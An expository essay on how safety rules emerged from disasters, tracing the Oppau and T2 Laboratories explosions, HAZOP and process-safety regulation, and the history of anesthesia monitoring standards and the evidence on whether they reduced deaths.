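Spraying ended on September 19, and the next day workers began to blast the wall, probably with 13 shots, without incident. At 7:32 the following morning, two explosions four seconds apart left a crater 165 meters long and 96 meters wide. They destroyed more than 1,000 buildings in the town of Oppau. Kristensen gives the official count of 559 people dead or missing, while Hörcher (2016), in *Oppau 1921*, gives 507 dead and notes that sources differ.

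The 20,000 safe blasts at Oppau provided almost no evidence about the powder that exploded. Workers had fired most of them into fertilizer dried the old way. They had fired only 100 to 120 into the first sprayed material in that silo, and about 13 into the drier material from the summer. Kristensen shows that the explosion was therefore not a chance failure of a proven practice, as people often describe it.

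BASF had tested the share of nitrate, which does matter, but other properties matter too. German experiments after the disaster, which Hörcher summarizes, found that smaller particles, lower density and less water each made the fertilizer easier to detonate. The new drying process had changed all three. The dust may also have contained extra nitrate, but nobody can be sure because BASF measured its moisture and never its nitrogen content. BASF now thinks the blasting probably set off nitrate-rich dust, which then set off fertilizer of the normal composition, though it says the exact interaction remains unproven.

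Investigators at the time found this very hard to work out. British researchers packed the fertilizer tightly into steel pipes and part of a gun, expecting the confinement to help, but could not make it detonate. German researchers got an equal mixture of the two dry salts to explode when they packed it loosely, but they explained the result badly. Kristensen thinks the science of explosives was not yet good enough to explain it. The German parliament's committee said in its final report, quoted in BASF's *100th anniversary of the Oppau explosion*, that it could not reliably determine the cause. Official guidelines from April 1923 still stated that the 50 percent mixture was not an explosive.

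The German authorities banned blasting in fertilizer anyway. The ban was safe whichever explanation turned out to be correct, and it was fairly cheap to follow, because workers could break up the fertilizer mechanically. BASF's rule had allowed blasting as long as the nitrate content was right, which was safe only if nothing else about the fertilizer affected whether it could explode. Forbidding an act seems to require much less knowledge of a hazard than permitting it under exact conditions.

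Eight weeks before Oppau, a railway wagon of ammonium nitrate exploded at Kriewald, now in Poland, while workers were blasting the nitrate loose, killing 19 people. BASF apparently heard about this warning only after its own disaster. The people who most needed the information had no regular way to get it, as was also the case after an airline crew narrowly missed a ridge near Washington in 1974. But Kristensen doubts that hearing earlier would have changed BASF's practice, because the wagon held pure nitrate, which the company already knew could explode.

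### The hazard and operability study

About forty years later, the British company ICI developed a way to look for such problems before a plant started up. Its engineers were building much larger plants than before, and some worked badly. *HAZOP, Yesterday, Today, Tomorrow* (Crawley, 2018) reports that one took about three years to reach full capacity and that ICI abandoned another within six months of starting it. ICI's motive therefore seems to have been partly commercial.

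ICI adapted method study, a technique for improving factory work by questioning each step. In the early 1960s, a team of three met three days a week for four months to examine the design of a new phenol plant, according to SCI's *Safety first* (2016). Crawley dates this work to 1964 and the first trial of the fully developed method to 1968. The method became known as the hazard and operability study, or HAZOP.

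The team doing a HAZOP usually includes people who designed the plant and people who will run it. They divide the drawings into sections and agree on what each section should do. For each section, they take a parameter, such as flow, temperature or pressure, and combine it with a guide word, such as "no", "more", "less" or "reverse". Each sensible combination describes a deviation, a way the plant could depart from its design. For each deviation, the team lists possible causes, works out the consequences, and decides whether the existing safeguards are good enough. If they are not, someone has to fix the problem or find out more.

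In 2007, a reactor that needed cooling exploded at T2 Laboratories, a small company in Florida. The US Chemical Safety Board (CSB), a federal agency that investigates chemical accidents but does not write regulations, reported on the explosion (CSB, 2009). The table uses the CSB's findings to reconstruct one line of a study that T2 apparently never did.

| Step | Entry |
|---|---|
| Section of plant | Water supply to the jacket around the reactor |
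| Intended operation | From about 360°F, water enters the jacket and boils, which removes heat |
| Parameter | Flow |
| Guide word | No |
| Deviation | No water enters the jacket |
| Possible causes | The supply valve sticks shut; the air system that moves the valves fails; mineral scale blocks the pipe |
| Consequence | The mixture heats up and reacts faster; above 390°F, a second and more violent reaction begins and the reactor bursts |
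| Existing safeguards | An operator watches the temperature and can open a bypass valve; a metal disk bursts at 400 pounds per square inch to release pressure |
| Are they enough? | No. The bypass is useless if no water can reach the jacket, and the disk opens too late |
| Action | Add a backup water supply; test how the mixture behaves when it overheats; choose a disk that bursts at a much lower pressure |

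The team would then consider too little water, too much water and so on, then move to the next parameter and eventually the next section. This is slow, but it makes people consider failures that nobody at the plant has experienced. Much of the value depends on the consequences the team writes down. A team that had never heard of the second reaction might have written that the mixture would overheat and the disk would release the pressure, and then moved on to the next line.

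Most of Crawley's evidence that HAZOP works comes from individual cases. In 1984, a study for a North Sea oil platform found that a surge of gas could blow out a liquid seal in the equipment that removes gas from drilling mud, so the designers made the seal deeper. Crawley says that a similar seal failed on Deepwater Horizon, the drilling rig that exploded in 2010, and that the rig had a standard unit not designed for that well. In another case, a team applied HAZOP to a written procedure for adding chemicals to a batch and concluded that the procedure itself was dangerous.

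We can't tell from cases like these how many hazards the average study finds, but Crawley gives reasons to expect that it misses some. ICI designed HAZOP for large plants that run continuously, but companies often used it in the same way for batch processes, where each step needs separate treatment. Some leaders had only a few days' experience and recited every guide word, even in combinations that made no sense. Teams can become mentally exhausted within minutes, and companies sometimes failed to follow up on the teams' findings. Crawley also describes an offshore water tank that collapsed after water blocked its sloping vent pipe. Investigators used HAZOP to work out the cause, but Crawley thinks an ordinary study beforehand would probably have missed it.

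### Flixborough and changes to a plant

HAZOP remained largely inside ICI until an explosion on June 1, 1974, at Nypro's chemical plant in Flixborough, England. The explosion killed 28 people, according to *ICI leadership in process safety in Australia 1976 to 1996*. About two months earlier, the plant's staff had found a crack in one of a row of six reactors. They removed the reactor and connected the ones on either side with a temporary pipe so that production could continue. The pipe gave way, and a huge cloud of flammable vapor escaped and ignited. The official inquiry found that nobody had properly calculated the forces on the pipe.

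ICI staff taught the first HAZOP course for outsiders later that year, and SCI says it was fully booked. Even a perfect study of the original design would have missed the temporary pipe, which was not part of that design. Companies therefore also adopted a procedure called management of change. Before anyone alters equipment, materials or operating conditions, even temporarily, a competent person must review how the change would affect safety. Hörcher draws the same lesson from Oppau, where BASF changed a drying process without realizing that this also changed how easily the fertilizer could explode.

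### Laws about how to find hazards

In July 1976, a reactor at a factory near Seveso, Italy, overheated after workers shut it down for the weekend, and it released dioxin, a highly toxic compound, over nearby towns. The European Community responded in 1982 with what became known as the Seveso Directive. It required companies with large amounts of dangerous chemicals to identify how major accidents could happen, take suitable precautions and plan for emergencies. At the most hazardous sites, they also had to explain this to the authorities in writing. European governments tightened the directive after Bhopal and replaced it with a second version in 1996.

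In December 1984, about 40 metric tons of methyl isocyanate, a toxic chemical used to make pesticides, escaped from a factory in Bhopal, India. CSB's *Improving Reactive Hazard Management* (2002) cites an estimate of 2,000 deaths within a short period. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which regulates US workplaces, worried that something similar could happen in the US, and its investigations suggested that existing standards were inadequate. After several other serious accidents, Congress ordered OSHA to write a rule, and the agency issued the Process Safety Management standard in 1992.

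The standard has 14 elements, including requirements to collect information about chemicals and equipment, analyze the hazards of each process, write operating procedures, train workers, manage changes and investigate incidents. HAZOP is one of several methods a company can use for the analysis. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) issued a similar rule in 1996 to protect people outside the plant.

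These laws largely prescribe procedures and leave each company to decide what its plant needs. OSHA's standard does not set a temperature limit for a particular mixture or the amount of backup cooling it requires, because no regulator could do that for thousands of different processes. An inspector can easily confirm that a company has done a hazard analysis, but it takes expertise to notice that the analysis left out the most dangerous reaction.

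OSHA used a much more exact test to decide which plants the standard would cover. A process is covered if it contains at least a set amount of a listed chemical, or at least 10,000 pounds of flammable liquid or gas. Only 38 of the 137 entries on OSHA's list are there because they are highly reactive, meaning that they can explode or break down violently. OSHA took these from a 1975 National Fire Protection Association document that rates the instability of chemicals from 0 to 4, choosing those rated 3 or 4.

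### Reactive chemicals outside the rules

The association had designed its ratings to help firefighters in an emergency. The ratings describe how a substance behaves by itself or with water. But many accidents happen when people mix two chemicals, overheat one or use a larger quantity, so a substance that is harmless in its drum can still be dangerous in a reactor.

To see how much this mattered, CSB identified 167 serious US incidents between January 1980 and June 2001 in which a chemical reaction got out of control. Forty-eight of them killed a total of 108 people. CSB then checked whether the chemicals involved met the tests for coverage.

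| Rule | Chemicals covered | Chemicals not covered | Could not tell |
|---|---|---|---|
| OSHA standard of 1992 | 30% of incidents | 50% | 20% |
| EPA rule of 1996 | 20% | 60% | 20% |

These figures suggest that the lists are a poor guide to where these accidents happen. Only about 10 percent of the incidents involved chemicals that the fire association rated 3 or 4, while about 60 percent involved chemicals that it had not rated or had rated 0. The figures do not show whether the rules prevent accidents. CSB included incidents from before the rules existed, and it could not always tell how much of a chemical was present, so some processes with covered chemicals may still have been exempt. Nobody knew what share of all reactive processes the rules covered either, so nobody could compare accident rates for covered and uncovered processes.

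After a fatal explosion at Napp Technologies in 1995, six labor unions asked OSHA to add chemicals rated 1 and 2 to its list. CSB calculated that adding all of these and the remaining chemicals rated 3 and 4 would still cover less than half of the chemicals in the incidents it reviewed. Industry groups opposed expanding the standard, arguing that this would be expensive, especially for small businesses, and achieve little. OSHA dropped the issue from its plans in December 2001.

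The EPA had left reactivity out of its list altogether because it concluded it did not know enough to write criteria for reactive substances. This was a reasonable way to avoid setting criteria too early, but a plant could then have a serious reactive hazard and no duty under the EPA's rule to analyze it.

CSB found that more than 90 percent of the incidents involved hazards already described in publicly available literature. It had information about causes for only a fifth of the incidents, but in over 60 percent of those, people had failed to identify or evaluate hazards properly. A hazard that specialists know well can therefore still be new to the people running a plant. CSB recommended that OSHA cover dangerous combinations of chemicals and operating conditions, and explicitly require companies to evaluate reactive hazards. Its chair called the existing gap "a notable hole", according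 to CSB's *U.S. Chemical Safety Board Votes 5-0 to Recommend New OSHA, EPA*.

### T2 Laboratories

T2 Laboratories began by blending solvents. One owner was a chemical engineer and the other a chemist, but neither had worked with reactive processes. They decided to make MCMT, a gasoline additive, from recipes in old patents. The chemist ran about 110 test batches in a one-liter reactor and reported that the temperature never went above 380°F. After the explosion, the CSB's laboratory tests found a second, more energetic reaction that began above 390°F.

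The small reactor was also a misleading guide to cooling, because it needed none and the full-scale reactor depended on it. Heat escapes through the walls of a vessel, and a larger vessel has less wall area for each liter of contents. The full-scale reactor held 2,450 gallons, or about 9,300 liters. If it had the same shape as the small one, it would have had only about one twenty-first as much wall area per liter.

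T2 learned this from its first full-scale batch in January 2004, which heated up unexpectedly. The fifth batch ran out of control, and the tenth also got hotter than expected. CSB says that the company responded to these near misses by adjusting the recipe, without stopping to find the cause. T2 changed the recipe in each of the first ten batches, which made it hard to isolate the problem. After the eleventh, it told investors that the plant had started up successfully. In July 2005, it increased the batch size by a third, and CSB found no record that anyone had analyzed the effects. Earlier operating procedures had told operators what to do if cooling failed, but the version in use in 2007 did not.

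On December 19, 2007, T2 was making its 175th batch when the operator noticed a cooling problem and had a colleague call the owners. Ten minutes later the reactor burst, and its contents exploded with the force of about 1,400 pounds of TNT. Four people died, including the owner who was a chemical engineer, and 32 were injured, most of them at neighboring businesses. The CSB could not identify which part of the cooling system had failed, but considered insufficient cooling the only credible explanation.

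The reactor's original manufacturer had built it to the 1959 version of ASME's code, for pressures up to 1,200 pounds per square inch, although T2 later had the limit reduced to 600. The code dealt with the vessel's strength, but someone still had to know what the chemicals inside would do. During the second reaction in CSB's test cell, pressure rose at about 32,000 pounds per square inch per minute, fast enough to go from the 400 pounds at which T2's disk burst to the original limit of 1,200 in a second and a half. CSB concluded that once this reaction began, a disk set at 400, however large, probably could not have saved the reactor. One set at 75 probably would have, by letting the hot liquid boil off during the first reaction.

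A design consultant had told T2 to do a HAZOP, but the CSB found no evidence that the company did one. The CSB thinks a thorough study would probably have shown that T2 needed to test the reaction and check the limits of its cooling and pressure relief. That seems right, provided the study team included someone who knew about runaway reactions. The owners alone might have missed the danger, for the reason shown in the table.

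T2 was outside both federal rules. It used no chemicals on either list, and OSHA found that the mixture in the first step did not meet its definition of a flammable liquid. If OSHA's standard had applied, T2 would have been legally required to analyze the process and review the larger batch size. It is unclear whether T2 would have complied, since it left the highly toxic MCMT out of the reports it had to send to local emergency planners.

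### US rules and the Board in 2026

In its 2009 T2 report, the CSB said that neither OSHA nor the EPA had fully adopted its recommendations on reactive hazards. The EPA expanded its accident-prevention rule in 2024, but in February 2026 it proposed cutting back many of the additions. EPA's *Accidental Release Prevention Requirements* (2026) would change, among other provisions, those on studying whether a plant could switch to safer technology. The public comment period had closed by August, and a final rule was expected later in the year, according to the law firm Spencer Fane's *EPA Proposes Significant Revisions to Risk Management Program Regulations* (2026). The proposal would bring the EPA's requirements closer to OSHA's, but that alone would not add the reactive chemicals that OSHA's list leaves out.

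The Trump administration has also moved to abolish CSB. *Trump Moved to Eliminate Chemical Safety Board Before Deadly Spill Killed 11* (Ludwig, 2026) reports that it did so before a chemical tank failed in Longview, Washington, on May 26, 2026. The administration still wanted to close the agency in June, according to Maui News' *Trump administration wants to close the watchdog investigating West Virginia's chemical disasters*. CSB had to draw on more than 40 sources for its 2002 study because no single database had enough information about the causes of these accidents. It is unclear who would do that work if the agency closed.

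## How anesthesia turned near misses into a minimum standard

Anesthetists could not search for hazards in advance as ICI's engineers did, because the human body has no design drawings. For more than a century they learned mainly from deaths, but most doctors saw very few, and those who pooled their cases often disagreed about the cause. In the 1970s researchers also began asking anesthetists about near misses, and within about ten years the specialty had a short written standard for monitoring patients. Almost every American anesthetist came to follow it, although the evidence that it saved lives is weaker than the standard's reputation suggests.

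### Chloroform and the first case analyses

On January 28, 1848, 15-year-old Hannah Greener inhaled chloroform near Newcastle, England, so that a doctor could remove her toenail. Doctors had been using the drug for less than three months. *Anesthesia*, a list of early deaths published in 1852, records that she was very afraid of the chloroform, lost consciousness within half a minute and died about two minutes later. Her doctor had no monitor except perhaps a finger on her pulse, according to the Anesthesia Patient Safety Foundation's *APSF Newsletter* (1999).

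John Snow, a London physician better known for his work on cholera, collected these chloroform deaths and sorted them by how the patient had inhaled the drug. In *On the Administration of Chloroform* (1851), he blamed the use of handkerchiefs to give it. Of the first eleven patients on his list, seven had breathed chloroform from a handkerchief, one from a napkin and two from an inhaler. No medically trained person gave the drug in either inhaler case. Most of the operations were minor, such as pulling a tooth, so surgery was unlikely to have killed these patients.

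Snow's explanation was plausible, since someone who pours chloroform onto a cloth cannot control the strength of the vapor. He also had unusual experience. An 1858 obituary, *Dr. John Snow*, mentions a vast number of animal experiments and only one chloroform death among his own patients. But he did not know how many people had survived chloroform given by handkerchief and how many by inhaler. If most doctors used handkerchiefs, most deaths would involve handkerchiefs even if inhalers were just as dangerous.

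German surgeons later collected the missing totals. Their *Report of the Collective Investigation Committee on Anæsthesia*, published in 1895, gives 17 deaths in 32,723 uses of chloroform, or one in 1,924. It gives three deaths in about 19,000 uses of other drugs and mixtures. These figures made chloroform look more dangerous than the alternatives, but they didn't explain how chloroform killed people.

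### The Hyderabad Commissions

Doctors had two theories about how chloroform killed patients. Some thought it always stopped the breathing first, so an anesthetist who watched the breathing would have time to act. Others thought it could also stop the heart directly, without warning from the breathing. Edward Lawrie, a British army surgeon who ran the medical school in Hyderabad, India, held the first view. According to *Hyderabad Chloroform Commission*, an 1890 article, he had learned it from his teacher, the surgeon James Syme, and wanted to prove Syme right.

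At Lawrie's suggestion, the government of the Nizam, Hyderabad's ruler, appointed a commission in 1888. *The Hyderabad Commission on the Action of Chloroform* reported in 1889 that the commission had experimented on 141 dogs, anesthetizing some gradually and others with large or concentrated doses. The commission concluded that chloroform could not kill while breathing continued. In a speech reprinted in *Chloroform Administration*, Lawrie said the experiments had "conclusively decided" the matter.

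Many doctors remained unconvinced, so the Nizam's government offered £1,000 to bring out a representative of *The Lancet*, the London medical journal. The journal chose Lauder Brunton, who joined a second commission in October 1889. The commission experimented on 430 healthy, diseased, starved and fed animals, including monkeys. It got the same result under every condition "that human ingenuity could devise", according to an 1897 review, *The "Lancet" and the Hyderabad Commissions on Chloroform*. An 1894 summary of its conclusions in *Progress in Medicine* includes the claim that chloroform never appreciably affects the pulse except through overdose or interference with breathing, which gave anesthetists who believed it little reason to check the pulse.

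An 1893 editorial, *Report of the Third Hyderabad Chloroform Commission*, pointed out that other experimenters had got different results. Patients kept dying. In *Administration of Anæsthetics*, Richardson counted 48 recorded anesthetic deaths in the year before November 1895, 42 of them from chloroform alone. We can't tell whether the commissions' advice contributed, because nobody counted how many people had chloroform that year. But 37 of the 48 patients died before their operations began, which fits a sudden effect on the heart better than a gradual overdose.

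The British physician A. G. Levy found such an effect in cats and began publishing his experiments in 1911. Chloroform combined with a surge of adrenaline could make a lightly anesthetized animal's heart fibrillate, meaning that the muscle quivers and stops pumping blood. Fear releases adrenaline, so this may have killed some of the frightened patients on Snow's list.

The commissioners had mostly studied what happens when an animal gets too much chloroform, and in those cases breathing usually does stop first. Their hundreds of experiments were good evidence about overdose but poor evidence about light anesthesia, much as 20,000 safe blasts at Oppau were poor evidence about a drier fertilizer. The rule was premature codification because it covered two causes of death when its makers understood only one. Its advice to watch the breathing was sound, and anesthetists still do so, but it also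 encouraged them to disregard the heart, which was dangerous. Rule-makers can safely tell people to ignore a warning sign only if they know that no other cause of harm would produce it.

### From deaths to near misses

Even a very large count of deaths gives each hospital little to learn from. In *Study of the deaths associated with anesthesia and surgery*, Beecher and Todd (1954) reviewed 7,977 deaths among 599,548 patients who had anesthesia at ten university hospitals between 1948 and 1952. About one patient in 75 died, mostly from the disease that had brought them to the hospital. The APSF Newsletter puts the death rate from anesthesia in their study at about 1 in 2,000, which works out to roughly 300 deaths, or six a year at each hospital. Those deaths had many different causes.

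Jeffrey Cooper, an engineer at Massachusetts General Hospital, and his colleagues asked anesthetists about mistakes, most of which had done no lasting harm. They used the critical-incident technique, which psychologists had developed with military pilots. *Preventable anesthesia mishaps* (1978) describes 47 interviews with staff and trainee anesthesiologists at one hospital, which yielded 359 preventable incidents. Human error contributed to 82 percent of these, while outright equipment failure accounted for only 14 percent. Common errors included disconnecting the patient's breathing tubes, accidentally changing the gas flow and mixing up syringes.

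Like NASA's reports from pilots, the interviews could not show how often such incidents happened, but Cooper's team could learn from them what caused many of the incidents. A disconnected tube has the same cause whether someone notices it after ten seconds or ten minutes, and 359 incidents from one hospital show the pattern much sooner than a handful of deaths would.

Malpractice claims were another source of evidence. In 1985 the American Society of Anesthesiologists (ASA) began to study claims that insurers had closed, whose files describe severe injuries in detail. Anesthesiologists read 1,175 claims from 17 insurers for *Role of monitoring devices in prevention of anesthetic mishaps* (1989) and judged whether additional monitors could have prevented the harm. *Pulse oximetry for perioperative monitoring* (Pedersen, Nicholson and colleagues, 2014) reports that reviewers in a related analysis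 of breathing problems thought better monitoring would have prevented 72 percent of the injuries.

These judgments deserve some skepticism because the reviewers knew how each case had ended. *Mortality/Morbidity Committee Reviews International Safety Studies* (Cooper, 1992) describes an experiment in which researchers took 21 claims and changed the outcome of each, making permanent injuries temporary and temporary ones permanent. They gave 112 reviewers one version of each case. The reviewers were much more likely to call the same care inappropriate when they thought the injury was permanent. Claims also leave out patients who had the same problem and recovered, so they do not show how likely a particular mistake is to cause harm.

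### What the Harvard standard required

In the early 1980s, anesthesiologists made up 3 percent of the faculty at Harvard's teaching hospitals but accounted for more than 12 percent of malpractice payouts, according to *ASA 1986 Monitoring Standards Launched New Era of Care, Improved Patient Safety* (Eichhorn, 2020). Harvard set up a committee, chaired by John Eichhorn, to deal with this. In a newsletter summary of their work, Eichhorn, Cooper and colleagues (1987) trace the committee to questions from Harvard's malpractice insurer about whether major accidents could be prevented.

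The anesthesia department adopted the committee's standard in March 1985 and revised it that July. *Is There Minimal Essential Monitoring* (Gravenstein, 1986) sets out the requirements, which applied to planned anesthetics.

| What to monitor | How often | Method |
|---|---|---|
| Blood pressure and heart rate | At least every five minutes | Measurement |
| Electrical activity of the heart | Continuously, until the patient is about to leave | Electrocardiogram display |
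| Breathing, under general anesthesia | Continuously | At least one method, such as watching the breathing bag, listening to the breath or measuring exhaled carbon dioxide |
| Circulation, under general anesthesia | Continuously | At least one method, such as feeling the pulse or listening to the heart |
| Connections in the breathing system | Continuously, when a ventilator is in use | A device that sounds an alarm if a part comes loose |
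| Oxygen in the breathing system | Throughout, when an anesthesia machine is in use | An analyzer with a low-oxygen alarm |
| Temperature | No set interval | A thermometer or similar device within easy reach |

Two of these requirements closely match incidents from Cooper's interviews. The disconnection alarm warns of loose tubes, and the oxygen analyzer detects some accidental changes in gas flow. None of the requirements addresses syringe mix-ups, which a monitor can detect only after the drug has begun to act.

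The five-minute interval and the alarms were action rules, but for breathing and circulation the committee required continuous attention and let the anesthetist choose the method. It also waived some requirements where they were "clinically impractical". This flexibility probably made the standard easier to accept at nine hospitals with different equipment.

The standard was short because the committee wanted a minimum that every anesthetist could meet. *Standards for patient monitoring during anesthesia at Harvard Medical School* (1986) describes it as affordable and technically achievable in all settings, and reports that the expected resistance never came. Most anesthetists already did much of what it required. Gravenstein suggests a strict test for each monitor on such a list, which is whether a doctor would cancel a routine operation because it was missing. Few monitors pass, and anesthesiologists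 disagreed about which ones did. For example, some relied on a stethoscope taped to the chest, while critics told of anesthetists who failed to notice when someone secretly clamped its tube.

### How the standard spread

The Arizona Society of Anesthesiologists had endorsed monitoring guidelines a month before Harvard issued its rules, and these let anesthetists choose two methods from a list of three. Harvard used the stronger word "standards", and so did the American Society of Anesthesiologists when it adopted a national version in October 1986. Eichhorn writes that an anesthetist who deliberately ignored a national standard was certain to lose the lawsuit if the patient was injured.

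The first item in the national version required a qualified anesthetist to stay in the room. Some anesthetists had been leaving patients on a ventilator while they took a break or fetched supplies. The ASA encouraged but did not yet require pulse oximetry, in which a clip shines light through a finger to estimate how much oxygen the blood is carrying. Oximeters were just coming into wide use, and the committee did not want to demand equipment that some hospitals could not get. The ASA required oximetry in 1989. It also waited several years before requiring capnography, which measures exhaled carbon dioxide.

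Insurers gave anesthesiologists another reason to comply. The APSF Newsletter's *Good News and Bad News on Safety* (1987) reported that Harvard's insurer had cut its premium rating for anesthesia from 5.0 to 4.0, and that an insurer covering the rest of Massachusetts planned to cut its rating from 5.0 to 3.0 by 1990. Eichhorn says Harvard's anesthesia faculty paid 66 percent less for insurance in 1991 than in 1986. In 1990 the ASA's leaders told members that following the standard and using the newer monitors might help them negotiate cheaper policies.

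Islam and Auerbach report in *The Impact Of Intraoperative Monitoring On Patient Safety* that virtually all American anesthesiologists follow the ASA standard, although no US regulation requires these monitors. Lawsuits and insurance premiums can evidently enforce a professional rule about as well as an inspector would. But they reward anesthetists for following the standard whether or not each item on it works.

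### Did accidents fall?

When the rules first appeared, Gravenstein wrote that anyone looking for scientific evidence that they helped the average patient would "search in vain". Eichhorn (1989) looked for such evidence in *Prevention of Intraoperative Anesthesia Accidents and Related Severe Injury through Safety Monitoring*. He reviewed the insurer's records for about a million anesthetics given at the Harvard hospitals from 1976 to 1988, all to patients who were healthy or had only mild disease. He found 11 major accidents caused solely by anesthesia. Eight were preventable failures to ventilate the patient or deliver enough oxygen, and only one of the 11 happened after Harvard adopted the standard.

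With so few accidents, this could easily be luck. The dates suggest that about a quarter of the anesthetics came after the change. If the standard had made no difference, a rough calculation gives about a one in five chance that at most one of the 11 accidents would fall in that last quarter. Islam and Auerbach note that the difference was not statistically significant. Eichhorn had also helped write the standard he was evaluating.

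According to the APSF Newsletter's *Anesthesiologists’ Malpractice Premiums Declining*, the Massachusetts insurer had 27 major claims involving lack of oxygen in the 18 months before the end of 1986 and none in 1988. The article also compares a national study from the 1970s with later figures from another insurer, St. Paul. Anesthesia accounted for about 3.5 percent of malpractice claims in both, but its share of the costs fell from about 11 percent to 3.6 percent. Because these are shares of the total, a general fall in lawsuits would not explain the change.

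Safety probably did improve, but the insurers' figures can't isolate the effect of the written standard, because oximeters were spreading and training and drugs were getting better over the same years. The APSF's editors wrote in 1987 that mishaps seemed to have been declining for several years, which would mean the decline began before the ASA adopted its standard.

### The Danish oximetry trial

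J. T. Moller and colleagues ran the best test of any single monitor, a randomized trial of pulse oximetry with 20,802 surgical patients in Denmark. They published it in 1993, four years after the ASA made oximeters part of its standard. For planned operations, they randomly assigned whole operating rooms to use oximeters or not, and for emergencies they drew envelopes to decide. The staff knew which patients had oximeters because they had to respond to the readings, but the people who later assessed complications did not.

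| | With oximeter | Without oximeter |
|---|---|---|
| Staff detected low blood oxygen | 7.9% | 0.4% |
| One or more complications after surgery | 10% | 9.4% |
| Died in hospital | 1.1% | 1.0% |
| Deaths possibly related to anesthesia | 3 | 4 |

Low oxygen appears more common with oximeters in the first row because staff without them mostly failed to notice it. A smaller trial by the same group recorded oxygen levels in every patient but hid half of the readings from the staff. Low oxygen in the recovery room was 1.5 to three times less common among patients whose readings the staff could see. Anesthetists with oximeters also gave more oxygen, so they were detecting a real problem and acting on it, yet their patients did no better overall. The one encouraging result was that staff found signs of reduced blood supply to the heart muscle in 12 patients with oximeters and 26 without, though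 with so many comparisons this difference could be chance.

Pedersen and colleagues reviewed all five randomized trials of oximetry around surgery and found no evidence that it improves outcomes. They calculated that the Danish trial was large enough to have a good chance of detecting a fall in complications from 9.5 to 8 percent. A large benefit for ordinary complications therefore looks unlikely, at least in a rich country with well-trained staff. Still, 18 percent of the anesthesiologists in the trial said an oximeter had helped them avoid a serious event, and 80 percent felt more secure with one.

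Both could be right, because a monitor might prevent rare disasters without affecting ordinary complications. Cooper reports Moller's estimate that a trial would need about 500,000 patients to reliably detect a one-quarter reduction in heart attacks, and about a million for deaths to which anesthesia contributed. Eichhorn's study found one major accident in about 91,000 anesthetics, and at that rate a trial of 20,802 patients would most likely include none. Nobody is likely to run a larger trial, because many anesthetists would now refuse to work without an oximeter.

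Like the Hyderabad commissioners, the Harvard and ASA committees therefore wrote their rules before anyone had shown that patients did better under them. But the committees knew much more about the cause of harm. Nobody doubted that a patient on a ventilator suffers brain damage or dies if the tube comes off and nobody notices. A mistake would also have been less dangerous, since an unnecessary monitor mostly wastes money and staff attention. Still, staff who hear many pointless alarms may respond more slowly to a real one. Islam and Auerbach cite a study of an intensive care unit in which an alarm sounded every 37 minutes and 72 percent of the alarms led to no change in treatment.

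### The dispute over death rates

In 1999 the US Institute of Medicine's report *To Err Is Human* presented anesthesia as a model for the rest of medicine. It said that deaths from anesthesia had fallen from 2 in 10,000 during the 1980s to about 1 in 200,000 or 300,000. Lagasse disputed this in *Anesthesia safety* (2002). He collected 23 published death rates and added data from two hospital networks, where anesthetists' errors contributed to 14 deaths between 1992 and 1999, or about 1 in 13,000 anesthetics. He found no clear sign that the rate had been falling in recent decades.

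Much of the celebrated improvement seems to come from comparing death rates that were defined differently. Lagasse thought the figure of 1 in 200,000 probably came from Eichhorn's study, which counted only relatively healthy patients who died during surgery solely because of anesthesia. Lagasse counted all patients who died within two days if an error had played any part. When he restricted his own data to healthier patients and to deaths in which the anesthetist's contribution was major, the rate fell almost tenfold, to one death in 126,711 anesthetics.

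Later figures vary just as much. *Anesthetic-related cardiac arrest and its mortality* (2002) covers 72,959 anesthetics at one US teaching hospital, where reviewers decided which cardiac arrests were due to anesthesia. *Epidemiology of anesthesia-related mortality in the United States, 1999-2005* covers the whole country and includes deaths from anesthetic overdoses and side effects.

| Source | Deaths counted | Approximate rate |
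|---|---|---|
| Beecher and Todd, 1948–1952 | Deaths from anesthesia at ten hospitals | 1 in 2,000 |
| Eichhorn, 1976–1988 | Healthier patients who died during surgery, solely from anesthesia | 1 in 200,000 |
| Lagasse, 1992–1999 | All patients who died within two days, where an anesthetist's error contributed | 1 in 13,000 |
| *Anesthetic-related cardiac arrest and its mortality*, 1989–1999 | Deaths after a cardiac arrest due to anesthesia | 1 in 18,000 |
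| *Epidemiology of anesthesia-related mortality*, 1999–2005 | Anesthesia-related deaths per surgical hospital stay | 1 in 122,000 |

The same records can produce very different death rates, depending on which deaths are counted. Among 785,467 anesthetics in a database from the southeastern United States, reviewers attributed four deaths to anesthesia, or 1 in 196,000. They thought anesthesia had contributed to another 18, and including those raises the rate to about 1 in 36,000. Australia's reported rate rose from 1 in 79,509 in 1997–1999 to 1 in 56,000 in the next three years, but *Safety in Anaesthesia*, published by Asian Hospital & Healthcare Management, says anesthesia had not become more dangerous. Amalberti and colleagues put the rate for healthy patients at about one in a million and rightly added that researchers dispute the figure.

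Defenders of the specialty reasonably replied that safer anesthesia allows surgeons to operate on older and sicker patients, so a flat death rate can hide real progress. Lagasse acknowledged this possibility. Cooper and David Gaba, an anesthesiologist who studies accidents, defended the specialty's record the same year but conceded that it needed to do better for less healthy patients. Lagasse's rate is roughly one sixth of Beecher and Todd's, and both studies counted patients of all kinds. Their methods differed, but anesthesia has probably become much safer since the 1950s. The evidence that the death rate fell dramatically after the 1986 standard is much weaker.

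### What still depends on judgment

Monitors let anesthetists recognize from a reading some problems that once required judgment. Before many operations, an anesthetist slides a breathing tube into the windpipe, and it can easily go into the esophagus instead. Ellison Pierce, the ASA's president in 1984, pushed for national standards partly because anesthetists were discovering this mistake too late. With a capnograph, which measures carbon dioxide in exhaled air, they can usually tell within a few breaths, because air from the stomach contains little or no carbon dioxide. The rule is therefore to assume that the tube is in the wrong place if the capnograph detects no carbon dioxide.

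Deciding what to do is harder when the tube will not go in at all. Examining the patient beforehand misses many difficult airways, and each failed attempt can make the throat swell and the next attempt harder. Guidelines give a sequence of fallback plans, ending with an opening cut through the front of the neck, but the anesthetist has to decide when to move from one plan to the next while the patient's oxygen is falling. *Anaesthesia Impacts Perioperative Risk and Outcomes* summarizes NAP4, a British audit of serious airway problems. In most of the cases, the anesthetists had made no backup plan and had ignored established protocols and available equipment, including capnographs. The article puts the true death rate from airway problems at about 20 per million general anesthetics, twice the traditional estimate for all anesthetic causes combined.

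Anesthetists might have prevented some of those deaths by following the existing rules, but paying attention does not prevent every error. At least a third of the incidents that Cooper's group studied involved mental errors by people who were paying adequate attention, according to the APSF Newsletter's *Accident Analysis Points Way to Greater Safety*. Recovering from an incident often means working out what has gone wrong, which is knowledge-based work in Rasmussen's terms. An oximeter may show that the patient's oxygen is falling, but the cause could be a blocked tube, a collapsed lung or an empty gas supply, and each needs a different response.

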